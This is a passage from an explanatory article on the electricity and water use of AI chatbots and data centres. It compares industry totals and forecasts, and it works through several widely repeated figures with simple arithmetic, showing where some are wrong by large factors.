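The strongest disagreement is over whether a personal footprint is the right test. Joshi accepts that one person's queries use less energy than cooking or driving, but he boycotts generative AI as a political act against an industry he considers harmful, rather than to save grams of carbon dioxide. He compares the focus on single queries to fossil fuel companies' promotion of the "carbon footprint", which moved responsibility from producers to consumers. Belshaw also thinks blaming users is a poor strategy and that governments should regulate the companies.

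Masley agrees that changing the energy system matters more than personal habits, so the two sides disagree less than you'd expect from their tone. Joshi isn't boycotting chatbots to reduce his footprint, so a small footprint is no argument against his boycott, though the boycott isn't evidence that a query does much harm either. Joshi wrote that he had found no prominent environmentalist scolding people for using ChatGPT. Masley has since described organisations that refused to buy chatbot access because they worried about individual prompts, and the arithmetic directly addresses their concern.

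### What people do when they see an energy label

People might change their habits if they could see the saving, whatever its size. Klesel and Messer (2026), in *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?*, ran an online experiment in which 365 British workers each chose between two chatbots, one with five stars for performance and the other with three. A randomly selected 173 of them also saw energy grades from A to G, like those on European fridges, with an F for the five-star model and a B for the three-star one. Both were in fact the same model, GPT-4o mini.

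With the energy grades, 39.3 per cent chose the three-star model, compared with 4.7 per cent without them. That difference is far too large to be chance, although Klesel and Messer report a chi-squared statistic of 270 and their own counts give about 66. The effect was stronger among people who cared more about the environment.

Klesel and Messer also looked for a rebound, in which people who had made the green choice felt free to use the chatbot more. The two groups wrote a similar number of prompts of similar length, but the sample was too small to detect a modest difference. People who chose the B-rated model were less satisfied with it, with a median score of 5.33 against 6.00, and thought its answers were worse. Klesel and Messer call this a placebo effect, which is a likely explanation, but the participants chose their own model, so those who picked the B-rated one may have been harder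 to please.

The experiment gave participants one easy task in a session of about ten minutes, and they lost nothing by picking the weaker model. People would probably give up less quality when they have a legal question or a work deadline. Klesel and Messer expect a smaller effect in real use, and they note that the label might work less well on people who have heard that one person's queries hardly matter.

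A letter grade also has the same weakness as the comparison with a web search. It ranks the models without showing how much energy they use, so a model could get an F for using 0.3 Wh. Suppose the smaller model saves 0.2 Wh per query. A person who sends ten queries a day would save 2 Wh, or 0.007 per cent of the household's electricity. If labels moved 35 per cent of ChatGPT's queries to the smaller model, they would save 175 MWh a day, as much as about 6,000 households use. Klesel and Messer suggest that companies could get such savings without asking users to choose, by making the small model the default or by sending each question to the smallest model that can answer it.

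## If each query is small, why do data centres need so much power and water?

Data centres use most of their electricity for things other than chatbots, such as web searches, video streaming, online banking and companies' software. AI is a minority of their work, and typed questions to ChatGPT are a small part of the AI work.

Aczel and colleagues at the United Nations University estimated ChatGPT's part by assuming 2.5 billion queries a day at 0.42 Wh each:

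$$2.5\ \text{billion} \times 0.42\ \text{Wh} \times 365 \approx 383\ \text{GWh a year}$$

They also estimate that data centres used 448 TWh in 2025 and that AI accounted for roughly 20 per cent of this, or 90 TWh. A terawatt-hour is a thousand gigawatt-hours, so ChatGPT's text queries used about 0.4 per cent of AI's electricity and less than 0.1 per cent of the data centres' total.

The International Energy Agency (IEA) puts the 2025 total higher, at 485 TWh. A fifth of that is 97 TWh, and ChatGPT's share of it is still 0.4 per cent. The two estimates differ by 37 TWh, nearly a hundred times what ChatGPT's text queries use, so stopping all those queries would change the total too little to notice.

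383 GWh a year is an average of 44 megawatts. Rottenberg and colleagues, citing the IEA, write that a large data centre uses as much electricity as 100,000 households, or about 100 megawatts. On these figures, answering every text query ChatGPT receives would take less than half the power of one such data centre. The largest data centre under construction would use as much electricity as 2 million households.

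The totals for water are just as far apart. If cooling and power plants together use water at the US average rate, ChatGPT's text queries would consume about 1.6 billion litres a year. The IEA's estimate for all data centres in 2023, as given by Rottenberg and colleagues, is 560 billion litres, so the queries come to about 0.3 per cent of that. Aczel and colleagues' total is eight times the IEA's, mainly because they count far more water per kilowatt-hour.

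### Could the query figure be wrong?

ChatGPT's text queries would account for all of AI's 97 TWh only if each used 106 Wh, about 250 times the assumed figure. Their share would be 1.6 per cent at 1.7 Wh each, the mean implied by Oviedo and colleagues' totals, and 2.8 per cent at the old figure of 3 Wh. Even at the University of Rhode Island's 18.35 Wh for GPT-5, which is probably much too high, they would use less than a fifth of AI's electricity.

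AI's share of data-centre electricity is less certain. Reccessary's *Five charts reveal how AI drives soaring data-center energy use and emissions* quotes a report prepared for the IEA that puts it at 5 to 15 per cent in recent years. According to Rottenberg and colleagues, such estimates vary because operators find it hard to separate AI from other work, few publish electricity use by type of work, and researchers define AI differently. If the share was 5 per cent, AI used 24 TWh, and ChatGPT's text queries used 1.6 per cent of that instead of 0.4 per cent.

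### Where the rest of AI's electricity goes

Training and research account for part of the gap. Aczel and colleagues estimate that running finished models takes 80 to 90 per cent of AI's energy, which leaves 10 to 19 TWh for building them. In 2022, Facebook's researchers reported a larger share for building models, with 10 per cent of power going to experiments, 20 per cent to training and 70 per cent to use. Masley gives a figure of 40 per cent for training in the United States, which would mean 39 TWh if it held worldwide.

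The final training runs of famous models cannot account for that much. Aczel and colleagues cite projections of 100 GWh for a model like GPT-5, so a hundred such runs would use 10 TWh. Most of the training electricity probably goes to smaller models, failed runs and experiments. According to Rottenberg and colleagues, researchers may train or retrain models up to 5,000 times before the final run, usually on part of the data. Estimates for a single run also vary widely. For GPT-4, Rottenberg and colleagues cite 7.2 GWh, while Aczel and colleagues give 50 to 70 GWh, about seven to ten times as much.

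| Part of AI's 97 TWh in 2025 | TWh | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT text queries | 0.4–1.6 | Estimated energy times number of queries |
| AI text answers to web searches | under 4 | The IEA's figure if every search had one |
| Training and research | 10–39 | Rough shares of AI's total |
| Everything else | more than 50 | No direct estimate |

The last row covers other companies' chatbots, images, video, agents, business software, and older kinds of AI that choose adverts and recommend videos. Nobody has published how much these are used, but we can calculate how much use would account for the electricity in that row. A million people who each used 3 kWh of coding agents on 250 days a year would use 0.75 TWh a year, twice as much as ChatGPT's text queries. About 13 million of them would use 10 TWh. A billion AI images a day at 2.9 Wh each would use 1.1 TWh a year, and ten million of the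 most demanding video clips a day would use 1.5 TWh a year.

Advertising and recommendation systems could also use a lot of electricity, because they run constantly without anyone asking them to. Aczel and colleagues' figures imply about 0.002 Wh for a simple task such as checking an email for spam. At that rate, using 10 TWh a year would take 14 trillion tasks a day, or about 1,700 for each person on Earth. That may not be absurd for apps that score hundreds of posts and adverts whenever someone opens them, but the energy per score could be much higher or lower.

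Spare capacity adds to all of these. If Oviedo and colleagues' factor of 1.31 held for all AI work, about 23 of the 97 TWh would go to networking, spare machines and periods of low demand.

The IEA says there are no comprehensive statistics on how often and how intensively people use AI. Its indirect evidence is that the main providers reported three times as many active users and five times as much revenue as a year earlier. *The IEA Weighs in*, a blog post about the agency's 2026 report by a peer reviewer of its 2025 report, says that chatbot queries are a shrinking part of AI's demand and that we don't have a good idea of how much energy agents, business systems and video use. It also quotes the agency's finding that AI's energy use has shifted "decisively from training to inference".

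### Extra demand and the power plants that meet it

When demand for electricity grows, the marginal emissions are those from the plants that produce more, or are built, to meet it. Multiplying a query's electricity by the grid's average emissions per unit of electricity doesn't measure these, because the average includes power from dams and nuclear plants that would run anyway.

The grids that supply Google emit 345 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, so a 0.3 Wh query causes 0.10 grams. If gas generators on the site supplied the extra power, the query would cause 0.19 grams, using the CLEER dashboard's assumption of 640 grams per kilowatt-hour. If the power came from a new wind farm that the operator had paid for, the figure would be close to zero.

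Worldwide, the new electricity supply for data centres looks cleaner than the existing supply. Down To Earth's *Energy demand for data centres to double by 2030, AI biggest driver* puts the current mix at 30 per cent coal, 27 per cent renewables, 26 per cent gas and 15 per cent nuclear. Renewables should meet nearly half of the additional demand over the next few years, followed by gas and coal.

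In the United States, by contrast, the IEA expects gas to provide most of the additional supply until the end of the decade, according to e-mc2.gr's *Power-hungry AI data centres seen driving demand for fossil fuels*. The article also reports that a utility plans a large gas plant in Louisiana for a Meta data centre. Kitson (2026), in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*, reports that by 2030 gas is expected to supply about 60 per cent of the electricity for data centres in the United States, coal nearly half of that for AI data centres in China, and renewables around 70 per cent in the European Union. The same query could therefore have quite different consequences depending on where the company sends it.

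American developers are also building gas plants at data centres because grid connections take so long. The IEA expects 15 to 27 gigawatts of these plants by 2030, mostly in the United States. The sites need 30 to 70 per cent more generating capacity than their demand, since they have to keep running when a generator fails. *The IEA Weighs in* reports that developers have proposed 70 gigawatts of on-site power but only 5.6 are under construction, which suggests that many of the plans are speculative.

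### One grid and one town

Data centres used about 1.7 per cent of the world's electricity in 2025, based on the IEA's figure of 485 TWh and the world total of 28,600 TWh in its *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026). In Ireland, they use about 20 per cent, according to Rottenberg and colleagues. If national consumption is about 29 TWh, the figure de Vries used, that is roughly 6 TWh, or fifteen times what ChatGPT's text queries use worldwide. The Irish grid has to supply this power wherever the users live, and households and public services compete with the data centres for it.

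Data centres are a small industry worldwide, but they can be a large one in the places where they cluster. Almost half of American data-centre capacity is in five regions. Rottenberg and colleagues describe Belgium, where a congested grid is already slowing industry's switch to electricity, and northern Sweden, where new data centres could worsen the power shortage in the south of the country.

Planned projects are a poor measure of this strain. IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030* reports that 140 proposed British data centres could need 50 gigawatts, 5 more than the country's current peak demand. Drawing 50 gigawatts all year would use 438 TWh, almost as much as every data centre in the world used in 2025. Developers won't build all of these projects, but network companies have to plan for the connection requests before they know which projects will go ahead,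 and the queue can delay other customers.

A figure in watt-hours also doesn't show how suddenly the load changes. The IEA says that the power drawn by servers in an AI data centre can repeatedly swing by more than half their rated power within a second. Grid operators have to keep supply and demand balanced during these swings, so a data centre can cause problems that a factory with a steady load using the same energy would not. On-site batteries can smooth the swings.

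The Dalles, Oregon, a town of about 16,000 people, has unusually good water records because the city government released them in December 2022 after a legal dispute with The Oregonian newspaper. Google's data centres there used 355 million gallons (1.3 billion litres) in 2021. This was 29 per cent of the city's water use and nearly three times what the company had used five years earlier. That much water would supply the homes of about 12,000 Americans.

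ChatGPT didn't exist in 2021, so all of that water cooled machines doing other work. At Google's average rate, a year of ChatGPT's text queries would take less than half as much cooling water. The town couldn't have predicted the strain on its water supply from a per-query figure, because the strain depended on how many servers Google put in one place, how it cooled them, and how much water the town had to spare.

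### Cheaper queries and more of them

When a service becomes more efficient, people often use more of it, which reduces the savings. Economists call this the rebound effect. Suppose the energy per query halves. If the number of queries stays the same, total energy falls by 50 per cent. If people send 50 per cent more queries, it falls by only 25 per cent, so the rebound has cancelled half of the saving. If they send three times as many, total energy rises by 50 per cent. A rise in total use despite better efficiency is called the Jevons paradox, after the economist William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's coal consumption.

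Users of a free chatbot don't pay for its electricity, so the effect would come mainly from the companies' decisions. When each query costs them less, they can raise usage limits, let the model reason for longer, or add AI answers to searches whose users didn't ask for them.

According to the IEA, the energy used per AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year, yet AI-focused data centres used 50 per cent more electricity in 2025. If all their work had become ten times as efficient, they would have done fifteen times as much of it. Active users only tripled, so the work per user would have grown fivefold. Greater use of agents, video and reasoning could explain this, since the IEA says these can take hundreds or thousands of times the energy of a simple text query. Efficiency may also have improved less than tenfold for much of the work, particularly training.

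None of this proves a Jevons paradox, which would require estimating how much AI people would have used without the efficiency gains. Many would have started anyway because the models became more useful, but some uses, such as long agent sessions, would have been too expensive to offer at 2023 efficiency. Aczel and colleagues claim only that total impacts may still rise if lower impacts per use lead to more use. The 2025 figures are consistent with this, and they show that efficiency gains alone have not been enough to hold down AI's electricity use.

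### Forecasts for 2030

In April 2025 the IEA forecast in its central case that data centres' electricity use would grow from 415 TWh in 2024 to 945 TWh in 2030, or nearly 15 per cent a year. Rottenberg and colleagues describe this case as based on current regulation and industry projections. In the IEA's *Energy demand from AI*, electricity use by accelerated servers, which run most AI, grows by 30 per cent a year. The agency also modelled three other cases: faster adoption, greater efficiency, and growth slowed by bottlenecks.

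The forecast has hardly changed since. The IEA's April 2026 update gives 950 TWh, about 3 per cent of the world's electricity, with AI-focused data centres using three times as much as in 2025. According to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026), the agency's November outlook gives roughly 1,000 TWh in its Stated Policies Scenario. Aczel and colleagues also use 945 TWh and expect AI's share to reach 40 per cent, which would be 378 TWh.

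Small differences in the growth rate matter a good deal over five years. Starting from 485 TWh, the 12 per cent annual growth that Rottenberg and colleagues report since 2017 would give about 855 TWh in 2030, while the 17 per cent that the IEA recorded for 2025 would give about 1,060 TWh. The IEA thinks shortages of grid connections, chips and turbines make much faster growth unlikely before 2030, but that electricity use is more likely to exceed its forecast after that.

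Carbon forecasts also require an assumption about how clean the electricity will be. Kitson reports that the IEA expects data centres' emissions to rise by 70 per cent by 2030 while their electricity use doubles, so emissions per kilowatt-hour would fall by about 15 per cent. In Aczel and colleagues' forecast, emissions rise from 189 to 399 million tonnes, in exact proportion to electricity use, so they are in effect assuming that the grids get no cleaner.

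Data centres' electricity demand is forecast to grow by 530 TWh between 2024 and 2030, which is large for one industry but a modest 8 per cent of the growth in global demand, according to Reccessary. Electric vehicles (838 TWh), air conditioning (651 TWh) and industry (1,936 TWh) are each expected to add more.

Earlier forecasts have had mixed results. Data centres' electricity use grew by 17 per cent in 2025, matching the IEA's 2025 forecast, but one year is a short test of a six-year forecast. In January 2024, the agency forecast that data centres, AI and cryptocurrencies together would use 620 to 1,050 TWh in 2026, and its summary highlighted the top of the range. If data centres' use grows by another 17 per cent in 2026, it will reach about 570 TWh. Adding the 110 TWh that the agency estimated for cryptocurrencies in 2022 gives 680 TWh, near the bottom of the range.

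De Vries's 2023 forecast may have been too low. AI used an estimated 97 TWh in 2025, already within his range of 85 to 134 TWh for new Nvidia servers in 2027. The comparison is loose because the 97 TWh includes other companies' chips and older kinds of AI, and depends on the uncertain 20 per cent share.

### Is the query the wrong unit?

Aczel and colleagues argue that small impacts per task become "infrastructure-level loads" when billions of people use a service, and they want standard reporting of carbon, water and land footprints so that governments can plan for the total. *The IEA Weighs in* makes the narrower point that good data on chatbot queries is less and less useful for estimating AI's overall demand. Both are right about planning. A grid operator in Dublin can't plan from a figure of 0.42 Wh per query, because a company could halve that figure while doubling the size of its next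 data centre.

The industry totals support Masley's and Ritchie's view that skipping queries achieves little. If ten million people each gave up ten text queries a day, they would save 11 GWh a year, or 0.002 per cent of what data centres use. Data centres' annual electricity use grew by about 70 TWh in 2025. At that rate, it takes no more than two days to grow by as much as ChatGPT's text queries use in a year.

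The IEA addresses its recommendations to governments, regulators and grid operators, whose decisions chatbot users can influence only as voters. It wants them to press technology companies for better demand forecasts, offer faster grid connections to data centres that agree to cut their use when supplies are tight, and set tariffs that share the cost of new lines and power plants fairly. On its analysis, data centres can raise electricity prices where supply is short and lower them where there is spare capacity, because the fixed costs are then spread over more sales.

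However, people can affect the industry through their spending as well as their electricity use. The IEA says the pace of construction will depend partly on what investors expect to earn from AI, and companies now need outside capital to pay for it. A boycott that noticeably reduced subscriptions or business contracts could therefore affect how much gets built, even though each query uses so little power. The boycott would have to be very large, and it would work better against the heavy uses that companies are expanding to serve than against short questions to a free chatbot.

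## How do you test a slogan, and which famous ones failed?

Most people meet these estimates as a single number in a headline, and a calculator is usually enough to test it. The test has five steps:

1. Find out what the number measures and in what unit. It may describe one reply, a page of text, an image, a building or a whole industry, and it may be in watt-hours or kilowatt-hours.
2. Rebuild it from its inputs, such as power and time, or electricity and litres per kilowatt-hour.
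3. Scale it up to a year of queries, or down to one person, and compare the result with a total you already know.
4. Compare the cost of the electricity with what the customer pays.
5. Ask what the comparison leaves out.

The price check works because a company that sells text by the token can't keep charging less than it pays for electricity. Suppose it charges $10 for a million tokens and pays 6 cents per kilowatt-hour. A 500-token reply brings in half a cent, which buys 83 Wh, so a claim of 200 Wh per reply fails and a claim of 3 Wh passes easily. The check becomes much stricter if you include the chips, which cost far more than their electricity. At the $2 an hour that Epoch AI used, half a cent rents an H100 for nine seconds, during which the chip and its share of the server and cooling use about 2.6 Wh.

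The check fails if the company is selling below cost, and it is weak for flat subscriptions. According to a note from Global Footprint Network, $20 a month buys 200 kWh at 10 cents per kWh, enough for about 588,000 queries at 0.34 Wh. Even if each query used a hundred times as much energy, $20 would cover nearly 200 a day. Per-token prices are therefore a better test than subscription prices.

### A bottle of water per email

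In 2024 the Washington Post, working with Shaolei Ren of the University of California, Riverside, claimed that a 100-word email written with ChatGPT uses 0.14 kWh of electricity and 519 millilitres of water. The object and the unit are clear, so the claim passes the first step.

Dividing 519 millilitres of water by 0.14 kWh gives 3.7 litres per kilowatt-hour, an ordinary American rate for cooling and power plants combined. Any large error must therefore be in the electricity figure.

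In *WaPo is very wrong on ChatGPT energy use*, a programmer who blogs as hauntsaninja (2025) traced that electricity figure to a paper by Li and colleagues, Ren's own group, which the Post cited. That paper takes its figure of 0.004 kWh per page of text from OpenAI's GPT-3 paper. A page is about 500 words, or 600 tokens, so a 100-word email is about 120 tokens.

$$\frac{0.14\ \text{kWh} \div 120\ \text{tokens}}{0.004\ \text{kWh} \div 600\ \text{tokens}} = 175$$

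The Post's figure is 175 times the one in the paper it cites. hauntsaninja found no explanation for the gap and guessed that the journalists had multiplied the GPT-3 figure to allow for a newer model.

You can find the same problem from prices, without the source. OpenAI was charging $5 or $10 for a million tokens of output from GPT-4o, so the email would bring in 0.06 to 0.12 cents. At 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, 0.14 kWh of electricity would cost 0.84 cents, or 7 to 14 times what OpenAI was paid. The claim is even less believable once you include the chips. An H100 would take eight minutes to use 0.14 kWh, and renting one for that long costs about 27 cents, more than 200 times the price of the email.

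The margin depends on which model the Post had in mind. Fortune, repeating the claim, named GPT-4. According to hauntsaninja, the price of GPT-4-quality text had fallen sixfold since 2023, which puts the original price near $60 per million tokens. At that price, the email brings in 0.72 cents and the electricity costs only 1.2 times as much. Someone who compared only the electricity cost with 2023 prices might have accepted the claim, but renting the chip would still have cost 37 times the price of the email.

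You can also test a slogan by scaling it up. If each of ChatGPT's 2.5 billion daily messages used 0.14 kWh, the total would be 128 TWh a year, more than the 93 TWh that Aczel and colleagues estimate for all the world's AI in 2025. Most replies are longer than 100 words, so the implied total would be even higher.

hauntsaninja has worked at OpenAI since 2020 and so has an interest in a low figure. The post discloses this in its first line and uses only public information, and a reader can repeat both the comparison with the source and the price check. Its larger claim, that the Post was wrong by a factor of about 1,000, is less secure. It multiplies the 175 by the sixfold fall in prices, and prices can fall because a company accepts a smaller profit as well as because its models use less energy.

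Other estimates still support the larger claim. Epoch AI's estimate of 0.3 Wh for 500 tokens scales to 0.07 Wh for the email, about 1/2,000 of the Post's figure. Oviedo and colleagues' estimate of 0.31 Wh for 300 tokens scales to 0.12 Wh, about 1/1,100. At 3.7 litres per kilowatt-hour, the email takes 0.3 to 0.5 millilitres of water, or five to nine drops.

Nearly two years later, on 18 June 2026, Space Daily's *We tend to think of AI as a software problem* (2026) repeated the claim, with the bottle of water in its headline and the 519 millilitres in its text. The editors warned readers that the figure varies with the place, the season and the local power plants. But in Li and colleagues' calculation, moving a query from Ireland to Washington State changes its water use by a factor of about seven, far too little to explain a 175-fold or larger error.

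Space Daily also cited the technology companies' own water reports as outside support, but they contradict the email figure. At Microsoft's American rate of 0.55 litres per kilowatt-hour, cooling alone would take 77 millilitres for the email's 0.14 kWh. A billion such messages a day, about ChatGPT's traffic when the Post published, would need 28 billion litres a year. Microsoft, which supplied OpenAI's computing power, reported consuming 6.4 billion litres across all its operations worldwide in 2022.

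Five days earlier, *ChatGPT Just Writing An Email Is Consuming Far More Water* (Fadilpasic, 2026) had reported that one medium-sized GPT-3 query requires 500 millilitres of water. Li and colleagues gave 500 millilitres as the total for 10 to 50 replies, so this figure is 10 to 50 times too high. Fadilpasic also wrote that a single Google data centre consumed 23 billion litres in 2023. Space Daily gives 19.5 billion litres for all of Google in 2022, so the 23 billion is almost certainly the total for all of the company's data centres.

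### Two tablespoons per question

In June 2026 the Indian newspaper Free Press Journal said that a ChatGPT question uses about 29 millilitres of water, or two tablespoons. It credited the figure to the UN University study by Aczel and colleagues, and said ChatGPT's 2.5 billion daily prompts use about 3.8 billion litres a year.

Scaling up shows that the two numbers cannot both be right:

$$29\ \text{mL} \times 2.5\ \text{billion} \times 365 \approx 26\ \text{billion litres}$$

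The result is seven times the annual total given in the same sentence. Working backwards from 3.8 billion litres gives 4.2 millilitres per prompt, a little less than a teaspoon. A reader could find this error using only the article and a calculator.

The factor of seven arises because the 29 millilitres in the source is for an image, which Aczel and colleagues assume takes seven times as much electricity as a text prompt. The article's claim that an image uses about as much water as a text prompt should have been a warning, because generating an image takes far more computation than writing a short reply.

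The annual total was right, but readers are much more likely to remember the two tablespoons.

### A data centre and a town in Chile

In *Empire of AI*, a bestselling book about OpenAI, the journalist Karen Hao wrote that a data centre Google wanted to build in Cerrillos, on the edge of Santiago, could use more than a thousand times as much water as the town's 88,000 residents did in a year. Her endnotes show that she compared 169 litres a second for the data centre, from Google's filing, with 5,097,946 litres for the residents in 2019, from a Chilean document.

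$$\frac{169 \times 31{,}536{,}000\ \text{seconds}}{5{,}097{,}946} = \frac{5{,}329{,}584{,}000}{5{,}097{,}946} = 1{,}045$$

The division is correct, so repeating it doesn't reveal the error. Scaling the number down to one person does. The residents' 5.1 million litres a year come to 0.16 litres per person per day for drinking, cooking, washing and flushing the toilet. An adult needs two to four litres a day just to drink, and the average Chilean buys 180 litres a day from the municipal supply. Masley (2025) found the error this way in *Empire of AI is wildly misleading about AI water use*, though he rounded the result to 0.2 litres. He also scaled the claim up. A thousand times the water used by 88,000 people is the water used by 88 million, more than four times the population of Chile.

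Masley suspected that someone had labelled cubic metres as litres, and Hao (2025) confirmed this in a correction that December. The Chilean water agency's document used the word for litres, but its figures were in cubic metres, each of which is 1,000 litres. With the units corrected, the residents had used 5.1 billion litres, or 159 litres each per day, and the data centre's figure falls from 1,045 times the town's use to 1.045 times. In the corrected sentence, Hao writes that the data centre "could use more water than the entire population of Cerrillos". Undark (2025), in a story that first ran in WIRED, also reported the thousandfold error.

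Hao had noticed before publication that the figure looked odd. In a reply on Masley's blog, she explained that her Chilean collaborator had asked the water agency whether it had mixed up its units and got no answer. They then asked Chilean journalists and organisations that had followed the story, who supported the number but may well have been relying on the same document. Dividing the figure by the population would have revealed the error, and Hao accepts that such a check would have prevented it.

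Masley puts the error at a factor of 4,500 instead of 1,000 because he makes two further assumptions. He treats 169 litres a second as the permit's maximum and expects real use to be about a quarter of that, because Google's data centres in The Dalles, Oregon, used only about a fifth of a permit of the same size. He also compares the data centre with all the water the municipal system sells, including to businesses, whereas the book counted only homes. He concludes that the data centre would have used about 22% as much water as the town.

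He converts 3.8 million litres a day into 1.77 billion litres a year, but 365 times 3.8 million is 1.39 billion. Correcting the error lowers 0.22 to 0.19 and raises his factor from 4,500 to about 5,300, so the mistake weakened his case.

Hao declines to discount the permit because, she argues, there is no scientific consensus on what discount to apply to a building that doesn't exist yet, and companies can ask for more water later. Amazon, for example, asked the government of Aragon, in Spain, for 48 per cent more water at three data centres it already ran there. Her wording, "could use", is accurate for a permit. Something like Masley's estimate, a quarter of the permitted amount, is a better guide to what the data centre would probably have used. The thousandfold error is established, and both of them accept it. Whether to apply the remaining factor of four or five depends on what the comparison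 is meant to measure.

Hao also corrected the book's claim that AI could "consume" 1.1 to 1.7 trillion gallons of fresh water a year by 2027, which appeared in a passage stressing that data centres often need drinking water. Li and colleagues had forecast that amount for withdrawal, and put consumption at about a tenth of it. Masley calculated that the drinking water consumed at data centres is only about 3 per cent of the book's figure. Hao changed "consume" to "use", explained that some of the water goes to generating electricity, and compared the total with what the United Kingdom withdraws.

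The correction has itself been misstated. The introduction to a July 2026 interview by Bateman and Masley promises to explain why a bestselling book overestimated AI's water use by a thousand times. The book overstated only the ratio of one proposed data centre's water use to the town's, because its figure for the town was too low. Its figure for the data centre was the one in Google's filing.

### A server in milliwatt-hours

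Mistakes can also make AI's energy use look far too low. In *Separating Intelligence from Inference*, Vinjam and Narukulla (2025) argue that people should run AI models on laptops and office machines instead of in data centres. Their supporting table gives the energy per query for a question of 1,000 tokens and an answer of 500. The first row lists a server with eight H100 chips drawing 5,600 watts for 2.2 seconds, and puts the result at about 3.42 milliwatt-hours, when it should be about 3.42 watt-hours, 1,000 times as much.

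$$5{,}600\ \text{W} \times 2.2\ \text{s} = 12{,}320\ \text{J} = \frac{12{,}320}{3{,}600}\ \text{Wh} = 3.42\ \text{Wh}$$

The answer is a thousand times too small, and rebuilding the number is enough to show it. The other rows have the same slip:

| Set-up | Power and time | Printed per query | Power × time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud server, eight H100s | 5,600 W, 2.2 s | 3.42 mWh | 3.42 Wh |
| One H100 shared by 32 users | 21 W, 17.6 s | 3.3 mWh | 0.10 Wh |
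| Office machine shared by ten users | 720 W, 3.9 s | 0.078 mWh | 0.78 Wh |
| Apple M4 Max computer, one user | 40 W, 46.9 s | 0.52 mWh | 0.52 Wh |

The slip also shows up in the yearly totals. Vinjam and Narukulla assume a billion people sending 30 queries a day, or about 11 trillion queries a year, and put the cloud's total at 21.9 TWh. At 3.42 milliwatt-hours each, those queries would use 0.037 TWh. The published total implies 2 Wh per query, which doesn't match the corrected 3.42 Wh either. They also estimate that this service would need 35,000 H100s. At 700 watts each, those chips would draw 24.5 megawatts, about a hundredth of the 2,500 megawatts needed on average to use 21.9 TWh in a year.

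The printed figure is about a seventieth of Google's median of 0.24 Wh per query, and the corrected figure is about 14 times that median. The corrected figure is too high for a busy service because it assumes that each H100 handles only 85 tokens a second. In the benchmarks that Oviedo and colleagues collected, an H100 running a model of the same size generated about 1,800 tokens a second.

The unit slip appears in every row, so it doesn't change the ratios or the argument for laptops. But that argument does depend on how shared machines are treated. In the second row, 21 watts is already one user's share of a 700-watt chip, yet Vinjam and Narukulla multiply the result by 32 users. In the office machine's row they divide by ten users. Whether to multiply or divide depends on whether the table gives the speed for one user or for the whole chip, but the calculation should be the same for the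 cloud chip and the office machine. If they divided in both cases, the shared cloud chip would use 0.10 Wh per query, a fifth of what the Apple computer uses, and replacing it with personal computers would increase electricity use. Their estimated saving of 19 TWh a year depends on this inconsistency and on the slow chips.

### Water for 1.3 billion people

Aczel and colleagues estimate that by 2030 the world's data centres will have a water footprint of 9.3 trillion litres a year, enough to meet the minimum domestic needs of the 1.3 billion people in Sub-Saharan Africa.

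This claim passes the first three steps. The water figure is 945 TWh multiplied by about 9.9 litres per kilowatt-hour, the same world average they use elsewhere. Dividing 9.3 trillion litres by 1.3 billion people and 365 days gives 19.6 litres per person per day, and they use 20 litres as the minimum. The price check doesn't apply. Any problem must be in the comparison.

Twenty litres a day is very little water, so it makes the number of people very large. With other measures of a person's water use, the same 9.3 trillion litres would supply far fewer:

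| Water per person per day | What it measures | People |
|---|---|---|
| 20 litres | Minimum domestic need | 1.3 billion |
| 180 litres | Municipal water bought by an average Chilean | 140 million |
| 300 litres | Home use by an average American | 85 million |
| 1,600 litres | Total water footprint of an average American | 16 million |

All four comparisons are arithmetically correct. The last is closest to comparing like with like, because a person's total footprint includes the water needed to produce the goods they use, just as the data centres' footprint is the water needed to produce their electricity. Domestic need, by contrast, is water from a tap or a well. Much of the 9.3 trillion litres is evaporation from reservoirs or water used by crops grown for fuel, and most of it is on other continents, so using less of it would not give a household in Sub-Saharan Africa more to drink.

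The comparison still has a reasonable purpose. Aczel and colleagues are writing about who benefits from AI and who bears its burdens, and a minimum need doesn't vary with how wastefully people live. The comparison also conveys that the total is large, since 9.3 trillion litres is about three litres a day for each person on Earth. But a reader will probably picture data centres taking drinking water from 1.3 billion people, and the calculation doesn't support that.

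The figure also covers all data-centre work, not only AI. Aczel and colleagues expect AI to account for up to 40 per cent of it in 2030, or 3.7 trillion litres, which would meet the same minimum need for about 500 million people. They give both numbers, but Tech Newsday's *AI data centers could consume nearly 1,000 TWh of electricity by 2030* (2026) and Free Press Journal both attributed the whole 945 TWh to AI data centres. Checking what the number measures would have caught this error.

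The calculation is also incomplete in the other direction, since it leaves out the water that data centres use for cooling.

### Comparisons that flatter AI

Sam Altman's claim that 38,000 ChatGPT queries use as much water as one almond fails a simple arithmetic check. In September 2026, Free Press Journal divided a 2019 estimate of 3.56 litres for a California almond by Altman's earlier figure of 0.32 millilitres per query and got about 11,000 queries.

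Which water use each figure counts makes a bigger difference. The almond's figure includes the water used to grow it, while Altman's 0.32 millilitres per query almost certainly leaves out the water used by power plants. Including American power plants brings a query to about 1.4 millilitres, so one almond uses as much water as about 2,500 queries. Media Bias/Fact Check's *Does one California almond use as much water as 38,000 ChatGPT queries?* (2026) rated the claim mostly false and put the likely number between 1,000 and 10,000. California's legislators had by then passed two bills to make data centres more transparent, according to Becker, which could eventually allow a better check.

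Altman's figure is therefore about 15 times too low if you count the water used by power plants. His broader point still holds, since someone who sends ten queries a day would take eight months to use as much water as it takes to grow one almond.

In February 2026 Altman made a comparison that is harder to test. He argued that the fair comparison is between the energy a trained model uses to answer a question and the energy a person uses to answer it, and that AI has probably already caught up on that measure (Fortune, 2026). The arithmetic supports this. An adult's body uses roughly 100 watts, so ten minutes of thought takes about 17 Wh, fifty times Altman's figure of 0.34 Wh for a query. But the body uses that energy whether or not the person is answering a question, so asking a chatbot doesn't save it. The comparison leaves out that the query's electricity is added to the person's energy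 use.

### Five types of error

These mistakes, and some from earlier in the story, fall into five types. Each type has produced some numbers that make AI look worse and some numbers or retellings that make it look better.

| Type of error | Makes AI look worse | Makes AI look better |
|---|---|---|
| Unit slip | Cubic metres read as litres in the town's water use (1,000 times) | Watt-hours printed as milliwatt-hours by Vinjam and Narukulla (1,000 times) |
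| Lost object | An image's water given to a text prompt by Free Press Journal (7 times) | An error about one building described as an error about all of AI's water |
| Stale input | 3 Wh for an AI search | Altman's 0.34 Wh, from before GPT-5, quoted for newer models |
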